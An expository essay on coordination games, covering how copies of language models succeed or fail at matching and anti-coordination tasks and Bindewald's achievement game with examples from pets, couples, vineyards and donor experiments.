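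In Ana and Ben's game, a pair that differs with probability *d* would score 2*d* − 1. Several small open models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games, although they had positive scores in matching games. A score of −0.5 would mean the copies differed only one time in four. With two actions, each copy would have to put about 85% of its probability on the same one. They could have scored 0 by choosing each action half the time.

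The two models from leading companies, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. Two players who follow the same strategy in a game like Ana and Ben's can't score above 0, so something almost certainly distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, and a copy that knew its number, or whether it was choosing a row or a column of the payoff table, could have used that as a label. The researchers write that the copies had no player index to break the tie, but that claim fits the small models' failures better than GPT-5.6 Luna's success.

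This was harder in larger groups. In games between two teams, each with two or three copies, the researchers tested only the 11 open models because the other two cost too much to run. Most scored below 0 when players lost by crowding onto the same action. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did well with two actions, scoring about 0.5, but scored slightly below 0 with three.

Telling a model that its partner is a copy can lead to worse results even when the two need to agree. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal for free with a light, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The light is useful only if both attach the same meaning to it, and they have not agreed on one. GPT-5.2, playing Alice,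 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the prompt stated that Bob was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

### Removing one premise at a time

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the premises. In its test environment, DivvyBench, two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. They choose at the same moment and can't communicate. In one version they have to divide the targets, and if both choose the same one, neither gets it. In another, a target counts only if both choose it in the same step. A third version mixes the two kinds of target.

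One agent's instructions call it the Leader and the other's call it the Follower. In the table-top version at temperature 0, agents with only these names to distinguish them never managed to divide the balls, and neither did agents with identical instructions. "Leader" doesn't specify which balls to take, so both agents went for the same one, collided, and then changed their minds in the same way.

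Yuan and colleagues had agents write down what they expected their partner to do and then choose the best reply. When the agents had to meet, their predictions were right about 92% of the time. When they had to divide the targets, their predictions were right about 34% of the time on the first step and 30% afterwards, so watching the partner's earlier moves didn't help. An agent that simulates a copy of itself predicts the move it would make itself. If it then chooses a different move, the copy does the same, and the prediction is wrong. Agents that predicted each other still divided all the targets in 72.7% of games, partly because sampling at a temperature of 0.7 sometimes led them to choose differently and ten steps left room for six collisions.

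The method that worked best, Theory of Scene, does not use prediction. Each agent works out from the scene whether a target needs one agent or both. If the targets need dividing, it puts them in an order the other agent can also work out, such as alphabetical order, and takes the share that goes with its role. If the agents need to meet, it takes the first target in the same order. Averaged over the three versions, the success rate was 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for the predicting agents. In the dividing version, it was 99.3%, compared with 72.7%.

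To see how much the label mattered, the researchers kept this method and changed only what the agents knew about themselves. The table shows how often the agents divided all the targets.

| Difference between the agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| Numbers (A0 and A1) | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

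Agents with both a label and a rule nearly always succeed, while agents with only one of them fail. The 0.7% is one game in 150. Even at temperature 0, the unlabelled agents separated on about a fifth of the steps, so the copies weren't identical in practice. When the agents had to meet, they succeeded in all 150 games at every temperature, with or without a label.

Agents can also have different information about the targets. Yuan and colleagues showed one agent the list of targets in reverse order. They also relaxed the second premise by pairing an agent with one that used a different model or reasoned differently. The next table gives the results for agents that take whichever step seems most useful, without predicting anything. All had role names and ran at temperature 0.7.

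| Partner | Dividing the targets | Meeting at each target |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with the same list | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Copy with the list in reverse | 94.7% | 0% |
| Different model (Gemma-4-26B) | 53.3% | 98.7% |
| Same model, but predicts its partner | 97.3% | 88.7% |

With reversed lists, each agent starts at the top of its own list, which works well when they need to split up but very badly when they need to meet. Running the agents on different language models makes much less difference than one might expect, because different models often give similar answers. The last pairing succeeds because one agent chooses the obvious target while the other expects this and avoids it. Ana and Ben would separate in the same way if Ben always reasoned exactly one step further than Ana.

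Theory of Scene also worked with the reversed lists. The agents succeeded in 99.3% of games when dividing and 93.3% when meeting. They often sorted the targets by name, which gave both agents the same order regardless of how their own lists were ordered.

### Is randomness necessary?

Patil and colleagues answer yes for players who are alike in every other respect. They study teams of agents that all run the same program, which learns by trial and error. In a two-player game where the agents must choose different actions, ordinary methods never succeeded when each agent took its most probable action, and succeeded half the time when the agents sampled from their probabilities. With three players and three actions, the success rates were 0 and 22%, as with the three friends.

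In their own method, each agent broadcasts a random number and then pays attention only to agents with higher numbers. This gives each agent a different rank, which serves as a temporary label. The agents succeeded every time with two players and with three. Two agents have the same rank only if they draw the same number. If three players each broadcast ten random bits, there are 1,024 possible messages, and by the spare-action formula all three messages differ 99.7% of the time.

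Randomness without the ranking did no better than the ordinary methods. Even with the ranking, agents trained in pairs with three actions failed every time when a third player joined them. With five players, the agents never learned to take different actions, probably because random play succeeds only 3.8% of the time, which left them almost no successes to learn from.

Yuan and colleagues' results show that players don't need randomness when they have a label and a rule for using it, since the Leader and the Follower divided the targets in every game at temperature 0. Patil and colleagues accept a version of this point, writing that the difference between agents can come from the environment. In a food-gathering task where food reappeared in random places, agents without the ranking did about as well as agents with it.

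Yuan and colleagues show that raising the temperature can't replace a label, but their evidence doesn't support their broader conclusion that randomness never can. A higher temperature doesn't make a model choose evenly, and unlabelled copies at temperature 1 still mostly went for the same targets. Two agents that chose evenly among the remaining targets would collide with probability 1/8 on the first step, then 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2 as the targets ran out. They would finish in the minimum of four steps only 27% of the time, but 98% of the time within the ten steps allowed. That is better than the predicting agents and almost as good as Theory of Scene. Agents that choose evenly would do badly at meeting, though, because they would choose the same one of eight targets only one time in eight.

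Some copies of a model have also found their own way out of a loop. Recognising the loop is not enough, because every copy can recognise it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), agents in groups of ten often wrote that the group was oscillating but still failed to settle. In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) placed copies on rings of 3, 5 and 11 players, where each copy tried to choose a different colour from its neighbours. There were only two colours, so at least one pair of neighbours had to match. The copies had 15 rounds and could keep private notes. GPT-4.1 Nano stayed close to its starting position throughout. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, usually escaped, often after writing a note to wait a turn before switching.

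Waiting helps only if some players wait while others move. In one ring of five, players 1, 2 and 5 kept their colours, which let players 3 and 4 settle the remaining clashes. These copies ran at temperature 1 and each knew its own number and its neighbours' numbers, so neither the first premise nor the third held. On all three rings, a simple program in which each player updated its colour with probability 0.3 stayed closer to the minimum number of clashes than o3 did, although o3 was steadier once it reached the minimum. In a smaller trial, a copy of GPT-5.1 used its number directly, with a rule that the player with the smallest number switches and the others stay.

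## Players who care about different goals

Players whose tastes differ may be able to take different actions without the label or random draw that identical players need, since each can do what they care about most. Bindewald (2015), in *Achieving Multiple Goals via Voluntary Efforts and Motivation Asymmetry*, gives the example of a group of children who have to feed and groom several pets, one for each child. If one child stops working, the others may want to stop too. But a child who is "in love" with one of the animals will keep looking after it even if the others do nothing, and if each child loves a different animal, all the animals get the care they need.

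### Contributions, thresholds and motivations

Bindewald's model, the *achievement game*, has *n* players and *m* goals. Each player chooses how much effort to contribute to each goal from the same list of non-negative amounts, *c*₁ < *c*₂ < … < *c*ₖ. Player *i*'s contribution to goal *j* is *d*ᵢⱼ. The group achieves goal *j* if the players' contributions to it total at least a threshold, *g*ⱼ. If the total falls short, the effort is wasted, and any effort beyond the threshold adds nothing.

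Player *i*'s *motivation* towards goal *j*, written *w*ᵢⱼ, is the most that the player would pay to see the goal achieved. It has the same units as effort, and it can reflect a material reward, a feeling or both. The *motivation matrix* lists all these numbers, with a row for each player and a column for each goal. A player's payoff is the sum of their motivations towards the goals the group achieves, minus all the effort they spend:

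*u*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ᵢₘ*a*ₘ) − (*d*ᵢ₁ + … + *d*ᵢₘ),

where *a*ⱼ is 1 if the group achieves goal *j* and 0 if it doesn't. Players benefit from an achieved goal whether or not they worked for it, so everyone would like somebody else to do the work.

The stag hunt is a simple case, with two players and one goal that takes effort from both. If each values the goal more than their own share of the effort, there is an equilibrium in which both contribute and another in which neither does.

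The payoff has a separate part for each goal, and the model puts no limit on a player's total effort. A player's best action on one goal therefore doesn't depend on what they do about the others, so each goal can be analysed as a small game of its own.

### One goal for each player

An *individual purpose game* is an achievement game with as many goals as players, in which each player would meet the threshold of only one goal without help, and that goal is different for each player. If each goal has the same number as the player who favours it, then *w*ᵢᵢ > *g*ᵢ for every player *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ < *g*ⱼ for every other goal *j*. The game is *even* if all the goals have the same threshold *g*.

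It is *extreme* if every *w*ᵢⱼ for a goal other than the player's own is less than *c*₂ − *c*₁, the gap between the two smallest contributions. When the smallest contribution is zero, no player would make even the smallest positive contribution to another player's goal, even if they were certain it would decide whether that goal was met.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara have a cat, a dog and a rabbit. Each animal needs four hours of care a week, and each child can give each animal zero, two or four hours. The motivation matrix, in hours of work, is:

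| | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Clara | 1.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Ana would work up to six hours a week to keep the cat well, but only half an hour for the dog. Every favourite is worth more than four hours and everything else less than two, so this is an even and extreme individual purpose game.

Bindewald's *importance of being different theorem* has four premises:

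1. The game is an individual purpose game.
2. It is even.
3. It is extreme.
4. The smallest contribution is zero and the largest equals the threshold, so a player can do nothing for a goal or achieve it alone.

The game then has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which each player contributes *g* to their own goal and nothing to the others, and the group achieves every goal.

The proof works by crossing out plans that are *strictly dominated*, meaning that some other plan gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. Nobody uses such a plan in equilibrium, even as part of a mixed strategy. Crossing out one player's plans can make another player's plans strictly dominated, so the process can continue in the smaller game. Each child starts with 27 plans, which makes 19,683 possible profiles.

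The first step is to cross out every plan that includes work for another player's goal. If Clara gives the cat no hours instead of two, she saves two hours. At worst, the cat doesn't get enough care, a loss she values at 1.5 hours, so she is at least half an hour better off. In general, a player who drops a side contribution saves at least *c*₂ − *c*₁ and loses at most *w*ᵢⱼ, which is smaller. Each child now has three plans left: giving their favourite animal zero, two or four hours.

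The second step is to work out how much each player gives. Since nobody else will help the cat, it gets only what Ana gives it. From the cat she gets 0 if she does nothing, −2 if she gives two hours, which isn't enough, and 6 − 4 = 2 if she gives four. What she gets from the other two animals doesn't depend on her choice. In general, a player who contributes less than *g* to their own goal gets at most 0 from it, and one who contributes *g* gets *w*ᵢᵢ − *g*, which is positive. This leaves each player with one plan, and these plans form the equilibrium. Counting the small benefit each child gets from the others' pets, Ana and Clara end up with 3 each and Ben with 3.5.

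The order of the steps matters, because giving the cat four hours is Ana's best plan only once she knows that nobody else will help. If Clara did the work, Ana would do better by staying away. If Ana wrongly expects Ben to give the cat two hours, she will give two herself and the cat won't get enough time. So the children need to know a little about each other's tastes.

It also follows that Ana, as the formula describes her, isn't quite the child in Bindewald's illustration. A child who loves a pet might want to look after it herself, but Ana wants somebody to look after the cat and doesn't mind who, so she keeps doing it only as long as the others don't.

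The proof doesn't really depend on the two pets needing equal hours of care, and its other premises matter more. If the dog needed six hours and the rabbit two, the same two steps would work, provided each child could give exactly the hours their own pet needed and valued its care at more than those hours.

### When players can't pay alone

Suppose the children's parents allow no child more than two hours a week with any one animal. The first step of the proof still holds, so nobody helps with another child's pet. But Ana cannot save the cat alone in two hours, so she spends no time on it. Ben neglects the dog and Clara neglects the rabbit for the same reason. There is still exactly one equilibrium, but now no animal gets any care in it.

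The children could avoid this by working in pairs. If Ana gave two hours each to the cat and the dog, Ben to the dog and the rabbit, and Clara to the rabbit and the cat, every animal would get its four hours. Each child would work four hours and have the same payoff as before, 3 or 3.5 instead of 0. But Ana could then save two hours by abandoning the dog, which she would regret only as much as half an hour of work.

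Players who care more about each other's goals have a different problem, which is how to share the work. *Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (2026) uses a game in which two people each have 56 items to sort, and both get a bonus if together they correctly recycle at least 84. If the bonus is worth the effort of sorting all 56 items, any split that adds up to exactly 84 is an equilibrium, from 28 and 56 to 56 and 28. Of these 29 splits, only 42 each treats the players equally. Recycling nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither player can reach 84 alone.

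### When players care a little about other goals

The theorem applies only if the game is extreme, and this condition is harder to satisfy the more finely players can divide their effort. If the children can give any whole number of hours up to four, the smallest contribution is one hour. Clara values the cat's care at 1.5, so she would now help if her hour made the difference.

The choice of hours for the cat then has two pure equilibria. In the first, Ana gives four hours and Clara none. In the second, Ana gives three and Clara one. Ana prefers the second, which raises her payoff from the cat from 2 to 3, and Clara prefers the first, which gives her 1.5 instead of 0.5. If each acts as in the equilibrium she prefers, the cat gets only three hours, which is too few. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which Ana gives three hours with probability 2/3 and four otherwise, and Clara helps with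 probability 5/6. The cat then gets too few hours with probability 2/3 × 1/6, or one week in nine.

If the children could divide their time into quarters of an hour, every positive number in the matrix would be large enough to violate the premise. If they could give any amount of time, the premise would hold only if they were completely indifferent to the other pets, and few real groups are like that.

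The group succeeds in pure equilibria even without this premise. Suppose the cat got less time than it needs in a pure equilibrium. Anyone giving it time would gain by stopping, so it would be getting none. But then Ana would gain by giving it four hours, so this can't be an equilibrium. The same holds for any goal that some player is willing and able to meet alone. When the game isn't extreme, though, players can't be certain who will contribute, so their contributions aren't guaranteed to add up to the amount needed.

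### Shared favourites and orphaned goals

Now suppose that Ben loves the cat as much as Ana does, so both value its care at 6. Each can again give zero, two or four hours. Ana can do all the work, Ben can do all of it, or they can give two hours each, and all three are equilibria. The children have no way to know which one to choose. In one symmetric mixed equilibrium, each gives zero, two or four hours with equal probability. They give too little in three of the nine possible combinations, so the cat goes short a third of the time, whereas it never did when only Ana loved it.

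If Ben has switched to the cat, nobody loves the dog. Everyone values its care at half an hour, so in the only equilibrium it gets none. A goal can fail when no single player values it enough to do all the work, even if the group as a whole cares about it a good deal. Suppose the dog's care takes four hours of work and each child values it at 2.5 hours, or 7.5 hours in total. Nobody would do all the work alone, so it would be an equilibrium for the dog to get no care. It would also be an equilibrium for any two of the children to give two hours each. Those two would each gain half an hour's worth and the third would gain 2.5 hours' worth, so each child would rather be the third.

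A smaller goal can help. If the dog needed only two hours, one child who valued its care at 2.5 would be willing to do it alone. Bindewald proposes something similar for environmental protection, which most people rank below economic growth. A committed minority could choose less ambitious goals and achieve them itself, much as volunteer firefighters put out fires they didn't start.

### When players can obstruct each other

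The theorem allows players to dislike each other's goals. Suppose Ana is allergic to the dog, so her motivation towards it is −3 instead of 0.5. Since −3 is still less than two hours, all the premises hold and Ben still looks after the dog. Ana can't undo his work, because contributions can't be negative.

Bindewald acknowledges this simplification, which is a big one. Suppose Ana can spend two hours undoing two hours of Ben's work. If Ben gives the dog four hours, she gains by interfering, since she spends 2 to avoid losing 3. But if she interferes, Ben does better by giving up. If he gives up, she has no reason to interfere, and if she doesn't interfere, he does better by working. So there is no pure equilibrium. In the mixed one, Ben works with probability 2/3 and Ana interferes with probability 3/7, so the dog gets proper care only 38% of the time.

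Even without obstruction, achieving every goal may not be best for the group. If Ana's motivation towards the dog were −5, caring for it would take four hours and be worth only 2.5 hours to the three children together, but Ben would still do it.

### Is it difference that matters?

The proof needs only that each goal has exactly one player who would do the work for it alone. The same player can fill this role for every goal, although the theorem's name suggests that the players succeed because they are different. If Ana loved all three animals and the other two players cared very little, then in the only equilibrium she would work twelve hours a week and every animal would get its care.

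Taking different actions becomes important when effort is limited. If Ana has only four hours a week, she can look after one animal, and other people need to look after the other two. The model has no such limit, though most readers probably imagine one when they think of the children and their pets.

Unlike the individual purpose game, the all-different game also rewards players simply for taking different actions. Everyone in it has the same tastes, so it doesn't matter who takes which action. In the pets example, if Ana looked after the dog and Ben the cat, both animals would still get their four hours, but Ana could save her four hours and lose only 0.5. Each player's taste determines their part. This is why the all-different game has so many equilibria and a game that meets Bindewald's premises has only one.

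The theorem gets this result because, once the players have ruled out helping with each other's goals, nobody's best choice depends on what anyone else does. Ana gives the cat four hours because that is what she would do if she were an only child. So the theorem doesn't explain how players coordinate when their choices do depend on one another. As soon as two players share a favourite, they again have to settle who does what. Bindewald more or less accepts this, and describes the approach as a way to "change the game" so that players have less need to coordinate.

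That can still be useful. Being in a group gives each person a reason to wait for somebody else to do the work, and the theorem identifies a case where that reason disappears because there is nobody to wait for. It applies even the first time the players meet, and it doesn't depend on punishing those who do nothing, on reputations, or on an agreement about who does what.

Bindewald adds that mechanisms like punishment and reputation tend to make people behave alike, so they may work against someone who pursues a goal that only a minority cares about. A few highly motivated people may be the best hope for such goals. A group that can choose its members can also recruit, for each task, one person who would do it anyway.

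How often groups meet the premises is a separate question. *A survey suggests individual priorities are virtually unique* argues that the variety of people's priorities is evidence for individual purpose games, but ranking goals differently from everyone else is a much weaker condition than being willing to pay for one of them alone.

### Couples who pay for different things

Players with different tastes can also end up working toward different goals when the goals have no thresholds, so every bit of effort or money counts. In *Distributional effects in household models*, Browning, Chiappori and Lechene (2005) study couples in which each partner splits their own income between private spending and goods that both enjoy, taking the other's spending as given. They show that, in general, there is at most one shared good that both partners pay for, and only one partner pays for each of the others.

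In one example, a couple shares two goods, G and H, and the woman cares relatively more about G than the man does. If she were paying for both goods, she would want the couple to spend 8 on H for every 15 on G, while he would want 16 on H if he were paying for both. No single mix satisfies them both, so at most one of them pays for both goods. Who pays for what depends on her share of their joint income.

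| Her share of income | Who pays for G | Who pays for H |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/8 | him | him |
| 1/8 to 1/3 | both | him |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | her | him |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | her | both |
| More than 2/3 | her | her |

In the middle row, each partner pays for the good they care relatively more about, without any agreement or rule about roles. In the other rows, who pays for what depends more on income than on taste. When her share of the couple's income is very small, raising it slightly reduces spending on G, even though she likes G more than he does. She spends the extra money on herself, and he spends less on G because he has less money. In the example, raising her share from nothing to 1/8 cuts spending on G from 24% of the couple's income to 21%.

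A couple that divides the goods this way can still spend too little on them. Suppose her share is 40%, so that she pays for G and he pays for H. She stops when another euro spent on G is worth a euro to her. But it would also be worth 75 cents to him, so the couple would gain by spending more. The same happens with H. Browning and colleagues find that the outcome is inefficient whenever both partners have some income. Cornes and Itaya (2010), in *On the Private Provision of Two or More Public Goods*, find more generally that voluntary contributions typically produce too little of the shared goods and the wrong mix of them.

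Bindewald's players avoid this because his goals are all or nothing. Once the cat has had its four hours of care, a fifth hour is worth nothing to anyone, so Ana never stops too early. In a model where more care was always better, each child would do too little for their own pet, because they would ignore the value of that care to the other children.

Larger groups also tend to specialise, though less completely. Nakagawa's *On the Maximum Number of Players Voluntarily Contributing to Two or More Public Goods* extends the two-player result to larger groups whose members have different preferences. In general, the number of people who contribute to two or more goods can't exceed the number of goods. With three shared goods and a hundred people, at least 97 would contribute to at most one good.

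Bindewald's other example of an individual purpose is parenting, since parents devote themselves to their own children and do comparatively little for other people's. The model fits parents from different families well, but not two parents in the same family, who usually love the same child and so are more like Ana and Ben when both love the cat.

### Winegrowers and a shared disease

In the journal version of the paper, which has the same title, Bindewald and Atallah (2017) apply the model to winegrowers deciding whether to control a disease in their own vineyards. Atallah had already studied this problem in *Specification of Spatial-Dynamic Externalities and Implications for Strategic Behavior in Disease Control* (Atallah, Gómez and Conrad, 2016), which simulates two neighbouring vineyards, one selling its grapes at a much higher price. Leafroll disease, caused by a virus that insects carry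 from vine to vine, starts in the low-price vineyard and can spread to the other and back.

Each grower can do nothing or choose from 57 ways of controlling the disease. One of the best is to replace vines that show symptoms, test the vines on either side of them in the same column, and replace those that test positive. If both growers do this, they can expect to earn $91,000 and $31,000 an acre over 50 years. But when they decide at the same time, the only equilibrium is for neither to control the disease, and they earn $60,000 and $22,000.

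The outcome depends on the gap between the two growers' grape prices. Atallah and colleagues varied this gap while keeping the average price the same. When the gap was about $1,700 a ton or less, both growers controlled the disease. At gaps of about $2,300 and $2,900, neither did. At about $3,400, the low-price grower pulled out all their vines, which removed the source of infection, and the other grower controlled the disease alone. In the published version, Atallah and colleagues (2017) conclude that a wider price gap reduces the growers' total earnings.

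Bindewald and Atallah argue that differences in motivation could explain the outcome more generally than differences in the value of the crop. A grower's motivation is the most they would pay for a healthy vineyard, for whatever reason, so two growers who get the same price could still differ in motivation if, say, one was about to retire.

In terms of the achievement game, each healthy vineyard is a goal and its owner is the player who cares about it most. This is an individual purpose game only if growers can protect their own vineyards without help. Simulations by Atallah and colleagues suggest that this depends on how easily the disease spreads between vineyards. When it spread less easily, the low-price grower controlled it at the source and the neighbour did not need to act. When it spread more easily, neither grower controlled it, since each could expect reinfection from the other's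 vineyard.

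## Groups that ignore the less important goals

A group neglects none of its goals when each one has someone willing to handle it alone, as with the children and their pets. Other groups care a lot about one goal and only a little about another, and put all their effort into the first.

A group that ignores its less important goals is *prioritising*. In a division of labour, members also work on different things, but together they achieve every goal. Prioritisation is easier to confuse with coordination failure, because both leave some goals unachieved. A group has failed to coordinate if everyone would be better off in another equilibrium where it also achieved the abandoned goal. If achieving that goal would leave some members worse off, the group has a reason to drop it, although the members who care about it may disagree.

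### Two goals and three kinds of member

Bindewald studied prioritisation by using a computer to list the pure equilibria of small achievement games. To illustrate these abstract games, suppose that some volunteers look after a village hall with a leaking roof and an overgrown garden. Each volunteer can give each job nothing, half a day or a whole day. Each job needs half a day of work per member of the group, so it needs one day in total for a group of two, a day and a half for three, and two days for four.

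There are three types of volunteer. The table shows the most that each would give, in days, to see a job done.

| Type | Roof | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| O | 0.75 | 0.75 |

An A would give a whole day for the roof but not even half a day for the garden, and a B has the reverse preferences. An O would give half a day for either job but not a whole day. Each type's numbers add up to 1.5 days, so groups of the same size care equally in total and differ only in what they care about.

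In the group AB, the A repairs the roof alone and the B does the garden alone. Neither would help with the other's job, so this is the only equilibrium, and the group finishes both jobs.

In OO, neither volunteer would do a whole job alone, but each would do half if the other did the rest. Each job therefore has two equilibria, one in which both give half a day and one in which neither gives anything. With two jobs, there are four equilibria in total. The group finishes both jobs in one of them, only one job in two of them, and neither job in the last.

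In AA, both volunteers favour the roof, so they have the same three equilibria as Ana and Ben when both love the cat. The roof gets done in all three and the garden in none, so this group prioritises.

Bindewald gives each group four scores. The mean score is the share of goals the group achieves, averaged over its pure equilibria. The all-goals score is the share of those equilibria in which it achieves every goal. For the quitter score, he replaces one member at a time with someone who would give only a quarter of a day for each job, and averages the resulting mean scores. For the changing-cost score, he makes one job a day longer or a day shorter and averages the mean scores again.

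| Group | Mean | All goals | With a quitter | With changing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AA | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| OO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| AOB | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| AAA | 0.44 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| AAB | 0.33 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| AABB | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| OOOO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.46 |
| AAAA | 0.47 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| AAAB | 0.43 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

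The scores for four volunteers are also easy to work out by hand. In AAAA, the roof takes two days of work. All four volunteers can give half a day each (1 way), one can give a whole day, two half a day and one nothing (12 ways), or two can give a whole day each and the others nothing (6 ways). In all 19 cases, anyone who gave less would leave the roof leaking, so each case is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to do anything, because no volunteer can give two days alone. The group therefore repairs the roof in 19 of 20 equilibria and never works on the garden, so its mean score is 0.95/2 = 0.475.

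In AABB, only the two As care enough about the roof to work on it, and each would have to give a whole day, so they face a stag hunt. The two Bs face the same problem with the garden. Each pair has one equilibrium in which it succeeds and one in which it doesn't try, so the group finishes both jobs in one of the four equilibria.

### The odd one out

AAB has the lowest mean score of any group in Bindewald's results. The roof takes a day and a half, so one A has to give a whole day and the other half a day. Either A can be the one who gives the whole day, which makes two equilibria, and in a third neither does anything. The B will not help with the roof, and the garden also takes a day and a half, which is more than the B can give. The group finishes the roof in two of the three equilibria and the garden in none, so its mean score is 1/3.

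Swapping an A for a B therefore has opposite effects in different groups. It doubles the score of AA, from 0.50 to 1, because the B can do the garden alone. It lowers the score of AAA from 0.44 to 0.33, because the garden needs two people in the larger group and the B is no use for the roof. Different tastes help only if enough people care about each goal to achieve it.

This changes when a goal takes less work. If the garden takes one day instead of two, the lone B in AAAB does it in every equilibrium, and the three As still work on the roof. AAAB has the best changing-cost score of any group of four, at 0.53.

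### When one member loses interest

If one member of AAAA stops caring, the other three can still work up to three days in total on a job that takes two. They have six equilibria in which they share the work and one in which nobody works, so the mean score falls only from 0.475 to 6/7 × 1/2, or about 0.43.

AABB has no such slack, because if one of the As loses interest, the other can't finish the roof. The Bs can still do the garden, but they do it in only one of their two equilibria, so the score falls to 0.25. In OOOO, the remaining three would each give at most half a day, for a total of a day and a half on a job that takes two. Neither job gets done in any equilibrium, so the score is 0.

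AAAA can spare a member because it ignores the garden and so has twice the effort the roof needs, while AABB and OOOO need all the effort their members are willing to give. But the comparison counts only goals achieved, and AAAA never achieves more than one, so it has less to lose.

### How likely is each equilibrium?

The mean score treats every equilibrium as equally likely. AAAA scores well because it has 19 successful equilibria and one unsuccessful one, but the 19 differ only in how the volunteers split the same job. If the volunteers could divide their time into quarter days, there would be many more ways to share the work and the score would be closer to 0.5, although nothing important about the group would have changed.

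Having many ways to succeed also doesn't make success more likely in practice. If each A expects a different one of the 19 arrangements, the group may give too little time to the roof. Bindewald accepts the basic objection, noting that groups in experiments do not always choose the best equilibrium and do not choose all equilibria with equal probability. He also leaves out mixed equilibria.

The ranking depends heavily on what one assumes instead. The table compares four assumptions for the three groups.

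| Assumption | AABB | OOOO | AAAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every equilibrium is equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Each achievable goal succeeds half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The group always finds its best equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Members each pick an equilibrium at random and play their part in it | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

If groups are good at finding the best equilibrium, prioritising halves what AAAA can achieve. If members can't coordinate at all, AAAA does slightly better than the others. All four members of OOOO must happen to aim for success on the same job, which has a probability of 1/16, and both As in AABB must happen to aim for success on the roof, which has a probability of 1/4. In AAAA, a volunteer who gives a whole day makes up for one who gives nothing, so the roof gets at least two days 57% of the time.

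The result for a group with a quitter also depends partly on this choice. If groups always find their best equilibrium, AAAA and AABB both achieve one goal after losing a member, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.25 disappears. OOOO scores 0 under any weighting, because none of its equilibria achieves a goal.

Bindewald suggests that his results might help explain why societies have a political left and right. He imagines two shared goals, helping others and protecting the group from others, and argues that a society of moderates would make less voluntary effort than one in which some people favour each goal. The scores support this only modestly, because AABB and OOOO achieve equally many goals on average and the divided group does better mainly when a member loses interest. The explanation also depends on people on one side not obstructing the other, which is a strong assumption for politics.

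### Too many projects

Experiments on groups that have several goals, each with a threshold, provide evidence that can replace the assumption about which equilibria are likely. Many of these experiments concern donors. On the lending website Kiva, for example, 40 almost identical projects were asking for less than $350 each to buy stock for one-person clothing shops. Donors who spread their money evenly over such projects might fund none of them.

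Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2014), in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding*, put 240 people in Bologna into groups of four for 12 rounds. In each round, everyone received 55 tokens, which they could keep for 2 points each or give to a project. If a project received at least 132 tokens, each member of the group earned 1 point for every token in it plus a bonus, usually 30 points. Otherwise, the tokens given to it were lost.

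If all four members gave 33 tokens to the same project, each earned 22 × 2 + 132 + 30 = 206 points, compared with 110 for keeping everything. A member who gave 33 tokens to a project that failed was left with 44. The group had only 220 tokens, enough for one project, so it had to neglect the rest. The difficulty was agreeing on which one to fund.

This makes prioritisation a matching game. If four people each pick one of four identical projects at random and give it a quarter of its cost, the chance that they all pick the same one is 1 in 64. The researchers therefore compared a single project with several sets of four.

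| Projects on offer | Rounds with a funded project | First round only | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80.6% | 75% | 189 |
| Four identical | 47.9% | 0% | 143 |
| Four, one of them better | 80.6% | 75% | 188 |
| Four identical, one suggested at random | 63.2% | 58% | 166 |
| Four, one of them worse | 37.5% | 0% | 130 |

Adding three identical projects cut the success rate from about four rounds in five to fewer than half. Donors also gave less, 28 tokens on average instead of 37. Some of the loss was temporary, because groups that played together long enough often settled on one project. In the last four rounds, groups succeeded 56% of the time with four identical projects and 79% of the time with one. With 12 groups in each condition, this gap was no longer statistically significant.

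When one project had a higher bonus than the other three (30 points against 20), the loss seen with four identical projects disappeared. An on-screen message suggesting a randomly chosen project also worked as a focal point, and nearly all contributions went to that project. But more people gave nothing than when one project had a higher bonus. Over all 12 rounds, the success rate with the message was between the rates for one project and for four identical ones, and did not differ significantly from either.

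People will neglect a goal because it is less valuable, even when it is the only one they could easily agree on. Groups were offered three projects with a bonus of 40 points and one with a bonus of 30. Everyone could have recognised the 30-point project as the odd one out and funded it, which would have given them 206 points each. Instead, they tried to agree on one of the other three, which would have given them 216, and ended up with 59 points less than groups who had been offered only the 30-point project.

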